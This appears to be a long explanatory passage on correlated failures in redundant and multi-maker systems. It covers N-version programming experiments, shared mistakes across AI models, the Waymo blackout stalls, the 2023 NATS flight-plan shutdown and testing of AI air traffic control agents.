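Engineers allow for common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. They split each unit's failures into those it has alone and those that strike both units together, and call the shared fraction β. If each unit fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is

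βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Both detectors therefore miss at the same time about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both detectors fail once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 uses |
| 1% | 91,000 uses |
| 10% | 9,900 uses |
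| 50% | 2,000 uses |
| All | 1,000 uses |

With β at 10%, halving each detector's independent failures would reduce joint failures by less than 1%, while halving the shared failures would reduce joint failures by nearly half. A third detector would hardly help if the shared cause affects all three. A second copy of the same program belongs near the bottom of the table because both copies respond to the same input in the same way. This is how the main and backup systems at a British air traffic control centre both stopped in 2023.

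Robotaxis don't act as backups for each other in this way, and mixing makers affects how many stop at once more than how many stop over time. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each maker's whole fleet has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. With one maker, all 1,000 cars stop on one day in 1,000. With two makers that have 500 cars each, 500 cars stop on about two days in 1,000, so the average number of stopped cars is the same. But all 1,000 stop together only about once in 2,700 years if the failures are independent, or once in 27 years if a tenth of each maker's failures have a shared cause that stops both fleets. Two makers are safer if 1,000 stopped cars do more than twice as much harm as 500.

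### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the late 1970s, engineers proposed running several separately written programs side by side and accepting the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. They hoped for a large gain in reliability, which depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

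Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on the same million randomly generated cases and compared its results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so the universities' teaching doesn't explain the joint failures.

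About half of the faults affected more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, two of the points may be in the same direction from the third or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases.

Programs can fail together like this even if they have no parts in common and their authors share nothing, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one case in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard cases and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 cases. Two programs both fail on a tenth of a tenth of the hard cases, which is once in 10,000 cases overall. That is about the same rate as for the detectors with a β of 10%.

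Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment. They said the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow varied solutions. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had not tested independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that they failed independently.

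The evidence on that question favours Knight and Leveson, but they never claimed that variety was useless. In their experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority failed about one-seventeenth as often as single programs, and in NASA's, about one-thirtieth as often.

The UCLA experiment also showed how separately designed programs can fail to work together. Its programs passed one another intermediate results so that healthy programs could restore one that had failed. Some programmers had added variables that weren't in the specification. The other programs couldn't check or correct these variables, which caused a disagreement. The researchers then banned such variables. They had already ruled out different algorithms, partly because of possible timing problems. Knight and Leveson thought this left the programs practically identical.

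In an earlier trial of the radar task, correct programs rounded numbers differently, which made some look as if they had failed. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers, but it compared them less precisely. Four programmers had taken a shortcut, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and the lower precision helped turn that shortcut into a shared fault.

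### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several makers. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

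The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie nearly in a line. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that caused more than half of all failures. When two of the three programs had the same mistake, they outvoted the correct one.

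Using different coding agents reduced the overlap, but not by much. Ron and colleagues' data include 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once. When the same coding agent had written both programs, 65% of the pairs failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% when different agents had written them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among programs from different models gave 43 to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs, voting gave less than 30%.

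Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Part of the difference is probably because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies, so a mix of makers may provide less variety as models improve.

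*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that the correlation between models' errors averaged 0.53 within a maker's family and 0.46 across families. Chen also gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. This result rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that comparing makers two at a time can understate the risk that all of them fail together.

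Adding models can even make a vote less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

Shared mistakes also make a second maker's model less useful as a checker. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. But a copy of the same model would be a worse checker. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends monitoring AI agents with a model from a different family, since copies of one model can fail together.

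A buyer can measure the overlap instead of relying on brand names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much a compression program could shorten one model's text using patterns from another's. After correcting for chance, the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers about half as much as the most similar pairs. All these measurements are of language models, so the overlap could differ in software that steers cars or drones.

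### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

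Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had few problems until about 5 pm, when requests for confirmation rose well above usual and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm.

Even if every car is sensibly cautious, a whole fleet can be held up when all the cars depend on the same few people for help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 helpers can together answer 2,400 requests an hour. If 800 cars each ask twice per hour of driving, they send at most 1,600 requests an hour, and the helpers keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask four times per hour of driving, the queue grows until about 200 cars are waiting at any moment, for five minutes each.

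Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Not all of these had to do with dark lights, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a stalled Waymo blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to the company's hotline, mostly on hold. The hotline was a second shared queue, overloaded at about the same time as the first.

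Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the commission questioned Waymo at a conference in January 2026, where a company representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The commission also asked how long the stops had lasted, but Waymo gave only the number of stops in its written answer. The company knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

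A second company with its own remote helpers would have had a separate queue, so its cars might have kept moving until a stalled Waymo blocked them. But Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) notes that robotaxi companies around the world use remote helpers to varying degrees. The second company's helpers could therefore have been overwhelmed too.

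Having one maker made the repair simpler. Waymo set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell all its cars that an area has lost power. If the cars had come from ten companies, each would have had to learn the same lesson and write its own update.

Waymo's later recalls show the limits of this advantage. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis, nearly its whole American fleet, after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway work zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company issued two more recalls in November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

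One of the November recalls concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had updated the cars by 6 November. The other again concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company had stopped using freeways throughout the United States. A single maker can update every car quickly, but only once it knows how to fix the fault. Until then, a city that depends on that maker has no robotaxis on its freeways.

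### Shared suppliers

Products with different brand names can contain the same parts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, sometimes build them from the same base model, and test them on the same questions. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

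Suppose the imagined airport adds tractors from a second maker, and both makers use the same camera chip, site map and AI model for recognising objects. If the map omits a new kerb, both makers' tractors may drive into the kerb. If the chip overheats at 45 degrees, both fleets lose their cameras at the same time. If the AI model mistakes a grey tow bar for a shadow, neither maker's tractors stop for it. β is still high for all these failures, even though the airport has two designs of tractor.

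Sharing a satellite navigation system can also help agents avoid each other. If a disturbance shifts the calculated positions of a tractor and a drone three metres to the east, both positions are wrong, but the calculated distance between them is still right. If the two use different navigation systems and only one is disturbed, that distance may be wrong by up to three metres. A shared signal is therefore safer for keeping agents apart, but it makes it harder to notice that a tractor has left its lane.

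An airport can ask each maker to list its suppliers, and those suppliers to list theirs. The lists would reveal a shared chip or map, but probably not shared text used to train AI models. Testing can reveal some of the remaining overlap if failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. If two units each fail once in a million uses and share a tenth of their failures, a tester would see them fail together only about once in ten million uses.

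### When a second maker lowers the risk

Adding a second maker usually brings the largest benefit. If makers have equal shares of a fleet, going from one maker to two halves the share of agents that a single maker's fault can stop, while going from nine to ten cuts it only from 11% to 10%. Adding makers also gives agents more chances to misread each other. If agents meet at random, half of all meetings are between agents from different makers when there are two makers, and 90% are when there are ten.

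A second maker is most useful when the two designs rarely have to coordinate and engineers have decided what should happen if they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention that two separate programs control railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden. If their results differ, the signals turn red. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs stay too far apart, the system disconnects, and backup procedures let the crew fly on and land safely. In both systems, a disagreement between the programs causes delay or inconvenience but no deaths.

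Adding a second maker is more likely to raise the risk when its agents constantly meet the first maker's, share no protocol with them and can't safely stop. Two aircraft on a collision course can't stop while their computers resolve conflicting instructions. In simulation, pairs of aircraft with TCAS on one and ACAS X on the other did well because both systems used the same coordination messages and tie-break rule.

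A shared protocol can make units from different makers fail in the same way. The flaw that stopped TCAS from reversing its advice at Überlingen was in the standard for version 7.0, so another maker's units would have had it too. ACAS X chooses manoeuvres differently from TCAS, so a flaw in how one system chooses them may not be in the other.

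## Can dangerous combinations be found in advance?

Every extra maker adds combinations of agents that would need testing. Suppose 20 makers supply the agents at an airport, and each has five versions of its software in service, which makes 100 variants. Two agents that meet can form any of 5,050 pairs, including pairs of the same variant. There are 171,700 possible groups of three and 4,421,275 groups of four. One new version adds 101 pairs, because it can meet any of the 100 existing variants or another copy of itself.

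A thousand computers could test that many groups in about 22 hours, if each group of four needed an hour of simulated traffic and the simulator ran 200 times faster than real time. But this count covers only which variants are in each group. Suppose each agent can also be in any of ten states, such as turning or running low on battery, and the four can meet in ten kinds of weather and with 60 differences in timing. That multiplies the number of tests by six million, and the same computers would need about 15,000 years.

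### Testing fewer combinations

Testers reply that most of these combinations are equivalent. If two versions of a tractor's software differ only in how they report faults to the maker, the tractor will behave the same way around a drone, so one test can cover both. But someone has to judge which differences matter, and they can be wrong. The update at the imagined airport made tractors halt for hovering objects. A tester worried about collisions might have skipped it, since halting more often seems as if it could only make a tractor safer.

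Pairwise testing also saves work. Each test run combines many settings, and testers choose the runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Two versions of a tractor, two of a drone and two kinds of weather make eight combinations, but four runs can cover every pair.

| Run | Tractor software | Drone software | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Clear |
| 2 | Old | New | Fog |
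| 3 | New | Old | Fog |
| 4 | New | New | Clear |

The new tractor and the new drone are tested together in run 4, and each is tested in fog in another run. No run combines all three, so the tests would miss a failure that requires that combination.

The number of runs avoided grows quickly with the number of makers. With 20 makers and five versions from each, there are about 95 trillion ways to pick one version per maker. But 50 well-chosen runs, each with one agent from every maker, are enough to test every pair of versions from different makers together.

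There is some evidence that failures usually depend on few conditions. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the American standards agency, studied failures in several kinds of software in the early 2000s and found that most depended on only one or two conditions, and none on more than six. The owners of those programs could list the settings and choose test runs from them, but nobody has a complete list for an open system.

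Testers can also check each variant against a shared protocol instead of against the other variants, as the FAA does with suppliers of drone traffic management. A new variant then needs only one set of tests, however many others are in service. This works for everything the protocol covers, but it would not have caught the standoff between the tractor and the drone, which exchanged no messages.

### Why no method works for every system

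A system that passes a test with 20 agents can still fail with 21. In 1986, Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that checking whether a property holds for every possible number of interacting agents is undecidable, which means no computer program can do it for every system. This is true even if each agent has only a limited number of states.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. One version of the argument uses a row of parked tractors. Each tractor stores one symbol, like a cell in a computer's memory, and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Together the tractors can work through any program step by step. A tractor drives onto the runway if the program stops, but nothing more happens if the program needs more memory than the row has.

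Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the runway stays clear for every number of tractors. If the program eventually stops, it uses a limited amount of memory, so some row is long enough for it to finish and send a tractor onto the runway. If the program never stops, the runway stays clear however long the row is. A method that could always answer the engineer's question could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Testing longer rows can't prove that the runway always stays clear either, because if the program needs 10,001 cells, the runway will be clear in every test with up to 10,000 tractors.

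The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular system. The proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers any number of cars in a lane. Researchers have also found whole classes of systems in which a program can always decide certain properties:

- **Identical agents that meet in pairs and have no individual identities.** Steven German and Prasad Sistla showed in 1992 that a checker only has to track how many agents are in each state, and not which ones.
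- **Agents in a ring that take turns by passing a token.** Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that, for many properties, checking a ring of a few agents settles the matter for rings of every size.
- **Identical agents that broadcast messages to all the others.** Javier Esparza, Alain Finkel and Richard Mayr showed in 1999 that a program can decide whether such a group can ever reach a forbidden state. But they also showed that liveness, such as whether every agent eventually gets its turn, remains undecidable.

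Engineers could keep a shared protocol simple enough to belong to one of these classes, but they can't require the same of everything else the agents do, especially when the agents come from 20 makers.

A real airport also has room for only so many vehicles, so a computer could in principle check every state, but in practice there are too many. Thirty agents with ten states each have 10³⁰ joint states, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 32 trillion years. Programs that do this checking use shortcuts, which work best when the agents are alike or rarely affect one another.

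### What recorded traffic leaves out

Encounter models concentrate on situations that real traffic produces, which avoids wasting tests on impossible ones. Engineers build them in four steps.

1. They search radar recordings for aircraft that passed close to each other.
2. They describe each close approach by features such as altitude, speed, rate of climb, turning, and the angle at which the aircraft met.
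3. They work out how often these features occur together. For example, aircraft low down near an airport are more likely to be descending.
4. They draw new combinations at random with the same frequencies, and turn each one into a pair of flight paths.

A few thousand recorded approaches can supply millions of simulated ones this way, but the results depend on which recordings went into the model. For TCAS 7.0 with one disobedient pilot, Zeitlin and colleagues found a risk ratio of 9.7% in the American model and 23.1% in the European one. A third model, from the International Civil Aviation Organization, blends statistics from both regions, yet it gave 42.2%, higher than either. When both pilots obeyed, the blended model gave the lowest ratio of the three, 1.0%. Zeitlin and colleagues warn that a risk ratio is valid only for the conditions tested, including the behaviour of the pilots.

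A conclusion is more reliable if it holds in several models. Version 7.1 was safer than 7.0 in all three models when one pilot disobeyed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) then repeated the comparison with a newer American model and again found that keeping the old version was riskier.

These models are much less useful for agents that aren't in the recordings. If no delivery drone flew in the recorded airspace, the model will never generate one. Engineers can add a drone, but they have to guess how it will behave and how often it will meet an airliner. New software can also change the traffic. If a new system tells pilots to turn away earlier, some of the old encounters stop happening and new ones replace them, perhaps involving a third aircraft.

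Even with good traffic data, a simulation can fail to reveal a flaw if its pilots always obey. Engineers had used the same American model to evaluate version 7.0 before anyone proposed the repair. When both pilots obey, versions 7.0 and 7.1 have the same risk ratio, so no number of such runs would have revealed the reversal flaw that contributed to the Überlingen collision. Analysts later measured the repair with just 250,000 simulated encounters by using a special model full of encounters prone to that flaw, which they could build only because they already knew what to look for.

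### Three billion hours without a failure

Experience in service includes dangers that nobody thought to simulate, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires

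T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is 3 billion hours. At Europe's 12.5 million flight hours a year in the mid-2000s, the evidence would take 240 years to collect. If one failure occurred during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, or 380 years.

The system would also have to stay the same throughout. If 20 makers each released one update a year at different times, the mix of software would change every 18 days on average. In that time aircraft in Europe would fly about 600,000 hours, enough to show only that the failure rate is below one in 200,000 hours. Engineers can sometimes carry evidence over from one version to the next, but they have to show that the update didn't affect anything that matters.

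Simulation can supply the hours, since ten thousand computers running 200 times faster than real time would simulate 3 billion hours in about two months. Those hours would provide good evidence about the dangers the simulator can produce, but no evidence about other dangers.

### Two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris shut down the automatic processing of flight plans for British airspace, although the plan met all the international rules. Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The panel's report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), explains what happened.

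1. The airline's plan gave the route as a list of waypoints, which are named places on the map. EUROCONTROL, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added more waypoints, as it normally does.
2. The British computer had to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point. For the exit, it accepted only a waypoint that was also in the airline's original plan.
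3. EUROCONTROL had added the first two candidates, so the computer rejected them.
4. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. EUROCONTROL had added this one too, but the original plan contained another DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The computer treated them as the same place and accepted it.
5. The flight now appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived. The computer shut itself down, as its designers intended, to avoid sending false information to controllers.
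6. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, because it ran the same software. Both had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

Another program, a message switch, then made the failure harder to repair. The switch delivered flight plans to the computer and kept each one in its queue until the computer confirmed processing it. The computer never confirmed this plan, so whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent it again and the computer shut down again. The CAA's panel found that both systems were working as designed, which makes this loop a simple example of an interaction failure. It arose even though the same company had originally designed both systems.

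Staff could type in only about 60 plans an hour, while the computer usually handled about 800 in a busy period. Departure restrictions tightened until they allowed only 30 flights an hour. The engineers tried to solve the problem for four hours before calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which worked out how to remove the plan within about half an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it stopped. There were no safety incidents, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

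### Could anyone have found it?

NATS, the company that controls most British air traffic, concluded in its own investigation that at least six features of the flight plan had to coincide for the failure to occur. It said that testing every combination was not feasible, and that the computer had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018 without this happening.

By the same calculation as for flight hours, the computer's 15 million successes support only a failure rate below one in 5 million plans. It handled about 3 million plans a year, so even a system that failed every 20 months on average would have had a 5% chance of handling all 15 million without a failure.

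The main obstacle was that nobody knew, before the failure, which six features to choose from everything in a flight plan. Once those were known, 64 tests would cover every combination, if each feature is either present or absent.

The CAA's panel found that the programmers had left out a rule for handling repeated waypoint names. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, as the industry knew well. NATS had given the manufacturer a design document that explained how to handle them, but the solution was more complex than the programmers had expected. The panel thought that the manufacturer's tests, or the acceptance tests by NATS, should have revealed the omission, and recommended that NATS review how it checks software.

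The panel has the better argument. A tester with the design document could have written a flight plan to check that rule without predicting a flight from Los Angeles that passed Devil's Lake. That flight plan would probably have made the computer fail before it entered service.

A different design could also have limited the damage, even if nobody had found the flaw. The computer could have set the strange plan aside for a person and carried on with the others. NATS objected that the software had no way to tell whether one plan was wrong or many were. The manufacturer added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones may amend earlier ones. These are reasonable arguments for the first shutdown, but they hardly justify giving the same plan to the backup. In discussions with the panel, the manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

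### The U-2 over Los Angeles

A flight plan had caused a similar failure in the United States nine years earlier. On 30 April 2014, the plan of a U-2 spy plane stopped the main computer system at the control centre for the Los Angeles region. AOPA's *Dragon Lady stopped traffic* quotes the FAA's explanation. The plane was due to fly at 60,000 feet, far above the airliners, but the system treated it as a flight below 10,000 feet. It then tried to work out the many route changes needed to keep the plane clear of other traffic. This used so much memory that it interrupted the processing of other flights.

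People familiar with the incident gave a longer account to Reuters, which Carrier Management (2014) republished. The system limits how much data it accepts for each aircraft. Most flights go from one place to another and stay well below the limit, but the U-2 planned to enter and leave the area several times, which brought its data close to the limit. Its plan also lacked an altitude. A controller entered the usual 60,000 feet, but the system began to process every altitude from ground level up. That pushed the data over the limit, and the system kept restarting.

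The two accounts differ over which altitudes the system considered, but in both, a missing altitude led to far more calculation than the system could handle. The complicated route and the missing altitude would each probably have been harmless alone. Lockheed Martin had built both the plane and the control system, yet it didn't test this combination.

Controllers switched to a backup display and passed information to other centres by telephone and on paper slips. The centre shut down for 46 minutes, and airlines delayed more than 200 flights. Security experts told Reuters that ordinary testing should have caught the fault. Testers routinely enter absurd values, such as an altitude of minus one foot.

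The FAA began to require an altitude in every flight plan and made more memory available. It was confident that these changes would prevent the same problem and "other potential similar issues". In August 2015 the same type of system ran out of memory again, this time because of a software tool at controllers' workstations rather than a flight plan. The failure disrupted thousands of flights over several days.

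### Project Bluebird

Engineers in Britain are trying to find faults in AI air traffic controllers before these systems direct real aircraft. Project Bluebird, a collaboration between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of the airspace around London, a computer model that runs on recorded or live data from that airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

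The twin draws on more than 20 million flights recorded since 2016. The user picks one or more of the airspace's 32 sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft inside those sectors follow the agent's instructions, and aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded movements. A simulation of one sector runs about 50 times faster than real time.

Aircraft climb and descend differently depending on their weight, the wind and their pilots' timing, so the twin generates many plausible flight paths for the same instruction. An agent trained on one exact path could learn to rely on it and then fail in real traffic. When the twin predicted only the most likely path for descending Boeing 737-800s, its error in the rate of descent averaged 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model.

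In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, Hawk and Falcon, an exam based on the one NATS sets for trainee controllers. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety requirements. Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises in a fictional sector while an instructor watched, and an assessor then gave the final grades.

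| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor's comments recorded no case of either letting two aircraft get closer than the minimum distance. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, for example because the radio fails. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk did not do this. A simulation that counted only aircraft that came too close would have given both agents a perfect score.

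This is a promising way around the statistical limit. An expert who recognises a dangerous method doesn't have to wait for it to cause an accident, and the examiners needed only an hour and a half of traffic per agent. But their judgement is imperfect. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 exercises, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were about as consistent when scoring the agents as when scoring human trainees.

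The exam also revealed a problem that spread to neighbouring sectors. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, and one was far enough off to involve two sectors above. The developers changed Hawk's rules, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. Some of the trouble came from computing speed. Richard Cannon of NATS says in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up in real time. It then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork.

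But the exam left out most of what happens between controllers. It fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the agents never had to negotiate one or resolve a conflict with a neighbour. It also excluded spoken communication with pilots. When the twin replays recorded traffic outside the exam, aircraft in other sectors can't respond to the agent's actions unless a person or another agent controls them. Pepper and colleagues leave rare events such as radio failures to future work.

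They also note that no detailed published standard exists for approving either such a twin or the machine learning inside it. It isn't clear whether a regulator should approve the twin and the agents separately or together, because the two might behave unexpectedly in combination. For example, an agent trained in the twin might come to depend on one of the twin's errors.

Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that the partners planned a further step for 2026. An agent would use live data from the London control centre to instruct copies of the aircraft inside the twin, while human controllers directed the real ones. This kind of test, called shadow mode, exposes an agent to traffic that nobody selected, without endangering passengers. But no pilot hears the agent's instructions, so the test can't show how pilots or neighbouring controllers would react to them.

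The agent's eventual job is also undecided. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) says the agent could run a sector while a controller watches and intervenes, or the controller could run the sector and accept or reject the agent's suggestions. An agent that passes in one role would need new tests for the other, because the controller is part of the combination being tested.

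### Testing agents in groups

Some failures appear as soon as testers put a few agents together. Ten cars in a line on a Hungarian track amplified one another's braking, and two language models trained on different national rules blocked an ambulance. In both cases, the researchers already suspected the problem and designed the test to reveal it. Both tests used only a few kinds of agent, and the researchers could repeat them under the same conditions.

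For larger groups of AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025 that organisations test in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing the agents to do things that could cause harm. Organisations would also examine records of what the agents did and have people try to make them fail. Each method has different blind spots, so one may reveal a danger that another misses. Reid and colleagues don't report how many failures this approach catches.

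Their advice is for a single organisation that controls every agent. An airport with agents from 20 makers could follow it only if the makers supplied working copies of their software, which they may regard as a trade secret. The airport would also need advance notice of every update, and it could test only the agents whose makers took part. A visiting drone from an unknown operator would fly among the other agents without having been tested with them.

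## Can a failure be traced afterwards?

Since testing can't find every dangerous combination, investigators will have to identify some of them after an accident. With one agent, they may only need to read its log. When the agents belong to different companies, each log covers only part of what happened, and the logs' clocks may not be synchronized.

### A crash at a blind junction

At the imagined airport, a driverless tractor towing trailers is waiting to cross a service road beside the cargo shed, which blocks its view. A driverless staff bus is approaching at 8 metres per second and broadcasting its position. Each broadcast goes out 0.9 seconds after the bus measures its position, within the one second its specification allows. The tractor's software assumes that positions are at most 0.2 seconds old. It calculates that the bus will be 5 metres away when the last trailer clears the junction,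 so the tractor sets off. But the bus has been moving for 0.7 seconds longer than the software assumed, so it is 5.6 metres closer and hits the last trailer.

An investigator needs a record of what each agent knew, decided and did, the software version it was running, and times that are all on a common clock. In this case, the key evidence is the delay between the bus's measurement, which the bus logs, and its arrival at the tractor, which the tractor logs. If the bus's clock is 0.7 seconds fast, the delay appears to be 0.2 seconds and nothing looks wrong. If the clock is 0.7 seconds slow, the delay appears to be 1.6 seconds and the bus seems to have broken its specification.

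Five companies in two countries hold the evidence.

| What the investigator needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| The positions the bus measured and sent | The ground handler that operates the bus |
| The bus's software version and its specification | The bus's maker |
| The messages the tractor received | The airport company, which operates the tractor |
| The tractor's software version and why it decided to cross | The tractor's maker, on servers in another country |
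| Why the tractor took this route | The company that supplies the tower software |
| How far apart the clocks were | Nobody, unless someone measured it around the time of the crash |
| Which other agents were nearby | Nobody has a complete list |

International rules would have helped if an airliner had been involved, but they don't cover a crash between a bus and a tractor. Under those rules, the country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can send representatives.

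### Evidence that disappears

The tractor's maker might confirm that the software directed the tractor to cross but refuse to hand over the software because it is a trade secret. The investigator then couldn't rerun it with a longer assumed delay to see whether the tractor would have waited.

Remote updates can destroy the same evidence by accident. If the maker sends out a correction on the night of the crash, every tractor at the airport will run different software by morning. The correction may be sensible, but unless somebody kept a copy of the old version, nobody can reproduce the decision that led to the crash.

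Some agents no longer exist when the investigation begins. The program that sent the tractor past the shed ran for four minutes and shut down, and its working memory was lost. Reid and colleagues point out that the usual deterrents, such as dismissal and liability, don't apply to agents because their identities are so short-lived. Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable person or organisation should answer for each agent's actions.

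### Two causes and no culprit

Suppose the investigator obtains all the evidence. Courts often begin with the "but for" test, under which a party's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If the bus had sent its positions within 0.2 seconds, the tractor would have had its 5 metres. If the tractor's software had allowed for positions a second old, it would have calculated that there wasn't enough time, and waited. By this test, both designs caused the crash, although both vehicles did what their makers specified.

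The test gives no reason to blame one maker more than the other. A rule about how old a position may be would have settled which one was at fault, but the airport had no such rule. An investigator who only wants to prevent the next crash can recommend whichever change is cheaper, but a court deciding who pays may have to divide the cost between them.

The but-for test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose two tractors from different makers stop side by side on a taxiway, and either one alone would block an airliner. Under the test, neither tractor caused the delay, because the other would still have blocked the airliner.

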